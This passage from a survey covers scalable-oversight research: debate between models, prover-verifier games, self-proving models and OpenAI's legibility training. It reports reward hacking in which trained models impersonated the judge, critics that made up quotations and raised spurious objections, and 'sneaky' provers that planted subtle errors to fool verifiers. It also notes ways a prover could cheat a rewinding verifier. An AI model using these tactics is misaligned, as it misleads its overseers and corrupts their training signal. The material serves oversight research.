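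Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates and more practice. Bowman (2023) says in a talk about this work, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that the researchers hired much of New York University's debating team for several hours a week over several months. The debaters had read the story, while the judges saw only the excerpts the debaters quoted. Judges could ask questions and were supposed to commit to an answer only when they had a fully satisfactory reason for it.

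The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single debater, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer and takes questions from the judge. The assigned answer is correct half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates one model's answer and no opponent points out its flaws.

By the later stages, judges of debates were right about 84 per cent of the time, roughly 10 percentage points more often than in consultancy. The debates were 68 per cent as long as the consultancies. But even after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of the questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, trace many of the errors in the human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent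 who has read the story can quote that evidence.

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate no longer helped. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They compared 23 debater configurations, some of which used *best-of-N* selection, in which the model writes several arguments and submits the one that a judge model rates most convincing. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended right answers than wrong ones, so judges became more accurate as both debaters improved. The result held with human judges, who spent over 1,000 hours on the debates.

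The equilibrium argument predicts this for stronger play. But best-of-N only chooses among arguments the model would have written anyway, so it is a much weaker search for winning lies than training is.

### Hidden text and greater ability

A debater who has read the story has more information than the judge. The people who will supervise very capable AI systems face a gap in ability instead. They may have all the relevant material and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

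A hidden story makes debate easier in two ways. First, the debaters can support their claims with quotations that the experimenters' system certifies as genuine, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes. A liar can quote selectively but can't invent a passage, just as the liar in the 2018 digit game couldn't falsify a pixel. Second, the judge only has to read English to understand the decisive quotation, whereas someone judging a dispute about quantum chemistry may not understand the sentence that settles it.

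Bowman also points out that if a debate about a story runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore their arguments. This limits what such tests can measure. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They conclude that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking reasoning.

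In 2024, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and others tested debate between stronger models before weaker model judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. The questions covered mathematics, coding and logic, and some involved images. Debate still beat consultancy, but by less than in the hidden-story tests. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

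Consultancy is also a weaker baseline than it sounds, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A model that chooses its own answer is more useful, since most models would be right more than half the time. Kenton and Siegel's team therefore also tried *open* versions, in which the model picks its own answer. Elasky and colleagues used an open consultant as their main baseline.

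### Prompted debaters in 2026

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge with access to the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

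| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards a model for a mistake.

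Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge at this. The judges also did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony to summarize. Because they had only five pairings, the researchers call this explanation a hypothesis. If it is right, adding an opponent is not enough, and a developer would have to measure both conditions beforehand.

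In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life, for three turns each. The researchers asked judges for their view beforehand and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

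Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy produced no significant change (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). But the judges had only two answers to choose from, so their accuracy would also have risen, to about 50 per cent, if they had read the debate and then tossed coins. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate, and 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 right answers about one time in eleven. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that debate changed mistaken judges' minds than that it led judges to the truth.

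Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges deliberate. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The pattern reversed when a panel combined different models. This finding concerns discussion among judges, not the debate itself, but it is a reason not to assume that the truth is naturally more persuasive.

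### Debate against disagreement resolution

Some researchers think the adversarial format itself is the problem. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with *disagreement resolution*, a procedure based on mediation. Two expert models first answer a question independently. In debate, each must defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and either model may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A much weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

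The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three collections of expert-level problems. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two experts was right. They used two pairs of experts (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking) and two judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B). The table averages their results over both pairs and both judges. In double consultancy, the judge reads five turns of argument from each expert, but neither expert sees the other's arguments.

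| | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24.1% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 57.5% | 52.1% | 38.2% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 56.3% | 59.5% | 55.3% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 71.2% | 65.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert alone | 62.9% | 68.7% | 62.4% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, experts and judge, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between their answers would score 50 per cent. Debate did no better than that, and on Humanity's Last Exam it did considerably worse. Judges who read the experts' separate arguments were more accurate overall than judges who watched the experts argue with each other, so the exchange itself seems to have made judges less accurate here.

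But the winning procedure hardly uses the judge. The experts reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. So the 62.1 per cent mostly measures how often two cooperative experts settle on the right answer. A judge who always believed the stronger expert would have done slightly better, but would have to know which expert that was. In another test with the first pair of experts, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points, while stronger judges did 2.8 to 3.7 points better with debate.

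Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either procedure. Debate is meant to supervise models without that assumption. If developers rewarded two models for agreeing, the models could learn to agree on something false, the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared in 2018. The experiment is good evidence that prompted debate is a poor way to get answers from cooperative models. It can't show which procedure would remain reliable after training, because neither used rewards.

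### Training models to win

Ansh Radhakrishnan led a project at Anthropic that was training debaters by 2023. According to Bowman, two models based on Claude 2 each wrote one long argument about a QuALITY story, and a version of Claude 2 trained as a judge evaluated them. He reports that the debaters learned to win more often whichever side they were on, and that the judge became more accurate, though its scores were "still not great". Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) say in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the same project did not show a significant increase in accuracy. Both accounts could be right if the improvement was small.

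Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters through self-play, again on QuALITY, and reported that the training did make the judge more accurate. They assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time, so training also made debaters better at arguing for wrong answers, but they improved more when arguing for correct ones. This result is in the predicted direction, although the judge again could not see the story.

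In 2026 several groups moved to tasks where the judge sees everything. The most informative study is by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model writes a solution, the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the share of favourable votes is the reward. In the debate version, a critic writes an objection before the vote and is rewarded with the share of unfavourable votes. The same model writes both the solutions and the objections, and learns from both. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

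The baseline model's accuracy soon fell while its rewards kept rising, the usual sign of *reward hacking*, where a model exploits mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task. It learned to write commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. Meanwhile the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

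With a critic, the model didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the true answers. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning.

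The solver therefore became more honest in the sense that matters most, but the critic didn't. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work, because it gained no reward by conceding and could gain some by raising a quibble with even a small chance of swaying the judge. With a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

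The good result also depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every question, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The early runs are the clearest evidence so far against relying on the equilibrium argument alone, because the theorems assume a judge whom length alone can't sway. A drawback of the limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

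Lennie Wells and colleagues used a similar design to train debaters on mathematics, with a worse outcome. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. The model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words).

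The results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. Dewi Gould and colleagues used best-of-N selection as a substitute for training that takes less compute. They found that a critic improved accuracy, but that optimizing the critic as well as the solver added almost nothing. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Perhaps a fixed critic can withstand light optimization of the solver, but not thousands of training steps in which the solver can learn which errors the critic misses. If a fixed critic were enough, debate would be useful mainly as a second opinion, and the game between two learning players would matter much less.

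Unlike Guan and Hou in their small test of prover-estimator debate, none of these groups used a protocol designed to stop obfuscated arguments.

### Do models lose accuracy after a few turns?

Irving raised a more basic problem in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that in adversarial back-and-forth reasoning current models "can't get beyond a couple of turns", whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He attributed this to "decay in accuracy", meaning that the reasoning holds for a few steps and then fails, but he cited no study.

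Published results suggest that debate turns after the first critique add little. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that further rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from letting the solver reply to the critic when the judge was at full strength. Five-turn debate performed poorly in the study by Jiang and colleagues, which is consistent with these findings, although they did not measure accuracy turn by turn.

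*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives the most direct example of decay, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, did worse on a set of mathematics problems over several rounds of discussion. More copies of the model switched to a wrong answer when it came with long reasoning. But the copies discussed the problems as a group without a judge, and the example is a single case.

In other experiments, however, a third turn was useful when the judge needed more help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, adding a reply from the solver kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge. Gould and colleagues likewise found that extra rounds reduced the damage when a solver had over-optimized against its judge.

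These experiments stop at about five turns, so they can't confirm or refute a collapse in longer debates. A collapse might not matter much for protocols that need only one well-chosen objection, such as the basic form of doubly-efficient debate. It would matter more for recursive protocols, because a debater that loses track of the argument after three rounds could never finish a halving game of 20 rounds.

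## Prover-verifier games in academic research

A prover-verifier game has no critic, so the verifier has to decide alone whether to believe the prover's message. The 2018 debate proposal relied on an opponent to expose lies, whereas Anil and colleagues hoped the verifier would learn to check messages well enough to reject lies. The lack of a critic limits the game in theory, because a single message that the verifier checks without error can settle only problems in NP, while an ideal debate can settle anything in PSPACE.

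### Who commits first

The prover in the 2021 game always argues for "yes", and the verifier tries to give the right answer. Their goals therefore align when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". A good outcome is a verifier that is complete and sound.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the prover-verifier game, which differ in which player commits to a strategy first and in when the players learn which problem they face. A player's strategy is its neural network's weights, so the player that commits first fixes its weights while the other can still adapt.

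| Order of play | Is the equilibrium a reliable way of checking? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem (two versions) | Always | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Sometimes | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the problem | Not in general | The prover's messages carry no information |
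| Verifier sees the problem before committing (four versions) | Not in general | The verifier picks a rule that always gives this problem's answer and checks nothing |

The result for the first row assumes that the verifier's possible strategies include a perfect checking method. A verifier that commits to this method makes no errors, because the prover can then get a "yes" only by supplying a sound proof. Any worse strategy would lower the verifier's payoff, so it has no reason to choose one. The theorem doesn't apply to tasks that have no such method.

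### An example with two answers

A small example, adapted from the paper's proofs, shows how a verifier can come to ignore the prover. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to say whether it is 1. The prover sees the bit and can send either its true value or a blank, so the message "1" proves that the bit is 1.

The verifier replies with a probability that the bit is 1. Each player's penalty is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the verifier gave to that player's target answer. The penalty is 1 for a probability of 50 per cent, about 0.014 for 99 per cent, and about 6.6 for 1 per cent.

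Suppose the prover always sends a blank and the verifier answers "50 per cent" to every message. The verifier can't improve on this, because a blank carries no information. The prover can't improve either, because every message gets the same reply. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each player has a penalty of 1, although a perfect proof is available half the time.

When the verifier commits first, it answers "99 per cent" to the message "1" and "1 per cent" to anything else. If the bit is 1, the prover's penalty is 0.014 if it sends the proof and 6.6 if it doesn't, so it sends the proof. If the bit is 0, nothing it can send helps. The verifier's average penalty falls from 1 to about 0.014, so a verifier that commits first would not choose to ignore the prover.

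If the prover leads, it does better by hiding the bit. If it sends a proof whenever it can, the verifier learns that a missing proof means 0, and the prover's penalty in those cases grows without limit. Sending only blanks keeps the penalty at 1. This result depends on the shape of the penalty. If the prover were instead maximizing its average chance of a "yes", it would get 50 per cent either way and have no reason to hide the bit.

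Anil and colleagues also proved that ordinary training by small adjustments reaches the good outcome in one such game when both sides learn together. The verifier has to learn much faster than the prover, and the prover has to start out sending every possible message at least occasionally. The verifier then learns that "1" is trustworthy, which gives the prover a reason to send it more often. But this example is unusually easy because the rules make it impossible to forge a proof.

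### Two toy tasks

The researchers then trained small neural networks on two tasks. The first was the hidden-bit game with 16 possible messages. In the second, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look.

A verifier could reach high accuracy in training by learning to spot some habit of its particular prover rather than learning to check proofs. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further against it and by using a numerical optimiser to search directly for messages it would accept. For comparison, they trained another verifier alongside a prover whose objective was for the verifier to be right.

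| | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, retrained prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit, game | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus sign, game | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Either task, cooperative training | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns of the paper's tables must show specificity, the share of false claims rejected, as stated in the captions. The column headings are "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.

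When the image had no blue plus, the prover pointed to the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier learned to reject it. But the plus-sign figures are the best from four training runs. The verifier's performance also fluctuated during training, and the researchers chose the point at which it did best against the attacks. The experiment shows that cooperative training produced a gullible verifier, but not that the game reliably produces a robust one. Kirchner and colleagues later used a modified version of the game to train large language models.

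### Several rounds and a second prover

The 2021 theorem covers only verifiers that never accept a false claim. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this restriction severely limits the theorem, because interactive proofs get their power from allowing a small chance of error. Without that allowance, a verifier can decide only problems in NP, however many messages it exchanges with the prover.

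They show that the match between good protocols and equilibria breaks down once the verifier may err. In their example, the prover argues that a number from 0 to 3 is odd. The verifier always accepts the message "1", accepts "2" five times out of eight, and accepts "0" three times out of eight. An honest prover sends "1" for odd numbers and "0" for even ones. This is a valid proof system by the usual definition, since odd numbers always pass and even ones pass at most five times out of eight. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover gains by sending "2" when the number is 2.

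Hammond and Adam-Day also claim that an equilibrium can be an invalid proof system. Their example appears to be mistaken, since its prover could do better by sending a different message. The concern is still reasonable, because a verifier scored on average accuracy loses little by being wrong on rare problems.

Their own game therefore scores both players on worst-case error. Let *ε*_c be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and *ε*_s its highest on any false claim. The verifier tries to minimise *ε*_c + *ε*_s, and the prover tries to minimise *ε*_c − *ε*_s. They can exchange messages over several rounds. A protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading, and its soundness holds against every prover the game allows.

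"Valid" and "approximate" are both loose terms here. A protocol is valid if *ε*_c + *ε*_s is below 1, so a verifier could qualify by accepting every true claim 60 per cent of the time and every false one 50 per cent of the time. A single verdict from such a verifier would be of little use, though repeating the conversation can widen the gap between the two rates. A developer also cannot measure the worst case over all possible problems. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest training an adversary to find the hardest ones, and give conditions under which good average performance would be enough.

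Another version has two provers who share a goal and may plan together beforehand, but can't communicate while the verifier questions them. The verifier can therefore check their answers against each other. In theory, this extends the problems the game can handle from PSPACE to NEXP. A further version adds a *zero-knowledge* condition, under which the verifier learns the answer and nothing else. This might help a company stop others from copying its model.

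Hammond and Adam-Day tested the games on two tasks. In the first, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. The verifier learned to do this almost perfectly with one prover and several rounds, while debate and the single-message game brought no improvement. The task suits a verifier that can ask questions, because the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

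The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification or contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. After eight rounds of training, verifiers trained in the several-round games, with either one or two provers, were around 11 per cent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs. A change to the training method made it much more accurate. Under every protocol, the same change also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong every time.

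### Self-proving models

If a designer already knows how to check an answer, the verifier doesn't need to learn anything. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues used a fixed verification program with *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove to the program that it is correct.

Suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60. It can prove this with the equation 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 12, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 12 divides both numbers.

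Zhang and colleagues explain that soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's success at proving its answers is averaged over a distribution of questions. Soundness is guaranteed mathematically, so training can't weaken it, but the success rate depends on how well the model has learned. In one experiment, a transformer with 6.7 million parameters gave the right divisor almost 99 per cent of the time, but proved it only 60.3 per cent of the time after training on example proofs. Adding annotations to the examples raised this to 96.7 per cent. A failed proof makes the model less useful but doesn't mislead anyone.

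The drawback, as Chen and colleagues point out, is that the task must already have a proof system, which excludes tasks that depend on human judgment.

### One prover and human judgment

Chen and colleagues extended single-prover proofs to such tasks, mostly by checking random answers in computations with robust verdicts. The verifier must also confirm that it is checking the right questions, because a later question may depend on earlier answers. Their protocols do this in different ways and provide different guarantees.

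In the table, *ε* is the share of answers that can be wrong without changing the verdict, *ℓ* is the number of human judgments in the task, *n* is the length of the input, and *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps. The judgments fall into *d* stages, and each stage may depend on earlier ones. The figures leave out logarithmic factors and the repetitions needed for high confidence.

| Type of task | Sound against | Questions to people | Verifier's computing time |
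|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one stage | Any prover | 1/*ε* | *εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n* |
| Robust, several stages | Any prover | *d*/*ε* | *d*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) |
| Robust, using cryptography | Polynomial-time provers | 1/*ε* | 1/*ε* + *n* |
| Answers follow a low-degree polynomial, using cryptography | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | *n* |

With a million judgments in ten stages and *ε* = 1 per cent, the second protocol needs on the order of 1,000 human answers. But *εℓD* is 10,000 times the length of the longest chain, so the verifier may do more computing than running the task directly would require. Cryptography removes most of this work, but the guarantee then fails if the prover has enough computing power to break the commitment to its answers.

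*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that choice by using the developer's control of the machine the model runs on. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the state, and asks another. The prover can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no record of the first. Cross-examination in the 2019 debates relied on a similar idea.

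For robust tasks, the verifier needs about 1/*ε* human answers, and after a one-time preparation its computing time doesn't depend on the size of the task. The honest prover's time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the task. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but only if the verifier can rewind it completely. A model that can save notes about earlier questions outside the restored state could use them to cheat. A developer would therefore have to cut off an AI agent's access to files and the internet during the proof, which is a serious restriction.

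Guan and colleagues tested the protocol using the digit-recognition judge from the 2018 debate experiment in place of human judgment. On tasks of up to 67 million judgments, the verifier consulted the judge a median of about 76 times, with a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of error. If random checks alone account for that low chance of error, each check must have about a 30 per cent chance of finding a false answer, so the tasks must have been very robust. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only on tasks above about seven million judgments, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time.

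### When the person checking makes mistakes

In these single-prover protocols, human answers define what is correct and a computer is the verifier. Zhang and colleagues instead make a person the verifier and allow for mistakes in carrying out the checks. The person repeatedly checks some detail of a claim. The claim is accepted once enough checks pass, and rejected if any check fails or time runs out first.

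The guarantee requires upper limits on how often each check can pass a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Given these limits, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level set in advance, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has. If the time allowed is long enough to reach the threshold, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

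Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random finds the conflict 5 per cent of the time, so it takes 90 such checks to bring the chance of missing it below 1 per cent. If the organiser wrongly marks a met requirement as broken 2 per cent of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 90 checks only about 16 per cent of the time. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would be less work and more reliable.

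Random checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. To test a claimed product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This catches a wrong product at least half the time, so five checks done without mistakes would all miss it at most about 3 per cent of the time. With the same 2 per cent error rate per check, a true product would pass all five about 90 per cent of the time.

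Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on expert-level questions with a language model as the verifier, and did not measure how reliably people carry out such checks. The answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Applying the theorem to people would first require measuring how often they make mistakes and showing that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

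## Legibility training at OpenAI

In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues published the first large-scale trial of a prover-verifier game with language models. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were grade-school math problems instead of the toy tasks of the 2021 game. The researchers aimed for *legibility*, which they measured by how accurately people could judge a solution in a limited time.

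During training, a small model, the verifier, checked solutions in place of a human. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check. Using a model also let them vary how much weaker the verifier was than the prover. Unlike the judges in the debates about hidden stories, the verifier saw the whole problem, so the prover's only advantage was its ability. Because the verifier judged one solution at a time, they compare their set-up more to consultancy than to debate.

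### Training only for correct answers

For comparison, the researchers first trained a prover whose reward depended only on whether its final answer matched the known one. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right.

Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

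Some of this loss may be due to the length of the solutions. Nobody can read a long solution carefully in 45 seconds, and contractors knew from their instructions that they might not have time to read everything. The experiment therefore measured how quickly people could check a solution, not whether a patient reader would be misled.

### The helpful and sneaky roles

In the game, one model plays either a *helpful* or a *sneaky* prover, depending on its prompt. In both roles it should write a solution that convinces the verifier, but the helpful prover's solution should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. The sneaky prompt announces a "dishonest mode" and instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

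Kirchner and colleagues expanded a standard set of grade-school problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and split the result in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Training then alternated between two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of the solutions are correct.
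2. The prover learns by reinforcement to get higher rewards from this verifier, in a role chosen at random for each problem.

Both models return to their starting weights at the beginning of each round. Only the verifier's training data changes. It now includes the tricks that worked in the previous round, so the new sneaky prover has to find different ones.

Early tricks were crude. In one incorrect solution that fooled the verifier, the prover wrote at length about the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating how many glasses remained. By round 3 the errors were harder to spot. One problem asks how much two people each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a gallon costs $50 and covers 400. The sneaky prover uses a sensible method but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, when it is 2.875. Its solution therefore uses four gallons instead of three, and each person pays $100 instead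 of $75.

### The reward rule

The verifier learns to score a correct solution higher than an incorrect solution to the same problem. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores can be negative or greater than 1. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88 per cent that the higher-scoring solution is the better one, according to the verifier.

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and the rule subtracts the batch's average score from each one. Call the result the centred score, *V*′. The reward is then

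*c* × *h* × *V*′ if *V*′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise,

where *c* is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and *h* is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

Suppose a batch of four solutions has verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and that the first and last solutions are incorrect. The average is 0.5. In real training each role would produce its own batch, but using the same one for both makes the rewards easier to compare:

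| Verifier score | Solution | Centred score | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Incorrect | 1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | Correct | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | Incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets its lowest reward for a convincing mistake. The third solution is correct but gets the same penalty as the last one because the verifier scored it as unconvincing, so correctness alone doesn't earn a helpful prover a high reward. A sneaky prover gets its highest reward for the convincing mistake.

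The researchers also tried a simpler rule, in which a solution that suits the role gets its verifier score and any other solution gets −2. For the same batch, this gives −2, 1, 0 and −2 in the helpful role, and 2, −2, −2 and −1 in the sneaky role. This rule worked less well. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing. The two roles also developed different writing styles, so a verifier can score well by recognizing the style without checking any mathematics.

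To test this explanation separately, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution, and the results supported it. The roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training under the simpler rule. Under the main rule, the small model separated them almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last, when the verifier had no obvious stylistic clue to rely on.

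### The theorem and how practice departs from it

The theorem in the paper concerns an idealised game. The verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, and loses whenever the score differs from the truth (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). The prover's reward must meet two conditions:

- Any solution that suits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't, whatever the verifier thinks of them.
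- Among solutions that suit the role, a higher verifier score earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are part of a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading if and only if they satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness here means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of its solutions a score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of 0.

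If both properties hold, the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover already earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover gets the same score for every incorrect solution, so no player can gain by changing strategy. Conversely, suppose the verifier gives some incorrect solution a score above 0. A sneaky prover that can write anything will use that solution, which lowers the verifier's payoff. A verifier that moves first therefore chooses a strategy that gives every incorrect solution a score of 0.

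Like the 2021 theorem, the second argument assumes that an error-free strategy exists. A weak verifier can reject correct solutions it doesn't understand, but each problem must have at least one correct solution that it can distinguish from all incorrect ones. For tasks far beyond the verifier's ability, a developer would mainly want to know whether such solutions exist, but the theorem assumes they do.

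The experiment departs from the theorem in several other ways:

- **The provers.** The theorem lets a prover choose any fixed solution to each problem. A language model can produce only some solutions, and it produces them with some randomness.
- **The reward.** The rule that worked best breaks the first condition. In the sneaky column above, a correct solution earns −0.5 while an incorrect one earns −1, although the sneaky prover is supposed to be incorrect. The simpler rule respects the condition but trained worse.
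- **The verifier's score.** The trained verifier ranks solutions to the same problem against each other and never has to say that one is certainly right or wrong.
- **The order of play.** The trained verifier doesn't anticipate the best possible reply. It learns from the replies of earlier provers, and the next prover gets a limited number of steps to beat it.
- **The result.** Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate local equilibrium, and for high rates of completeness and soundness instead of perfect ones.

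The simpler reward, which satisfies the theorem, did worse than the one that doesn't. The researchers had tuned it less carefully, though, so it might do better with different settings.

### How weak can the verifier be?

The researchers varied the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to pretrain it:

| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow |
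| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | The helpful prover improved, and fooling the verifier took longer each round |
| Equal | The provers were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust |

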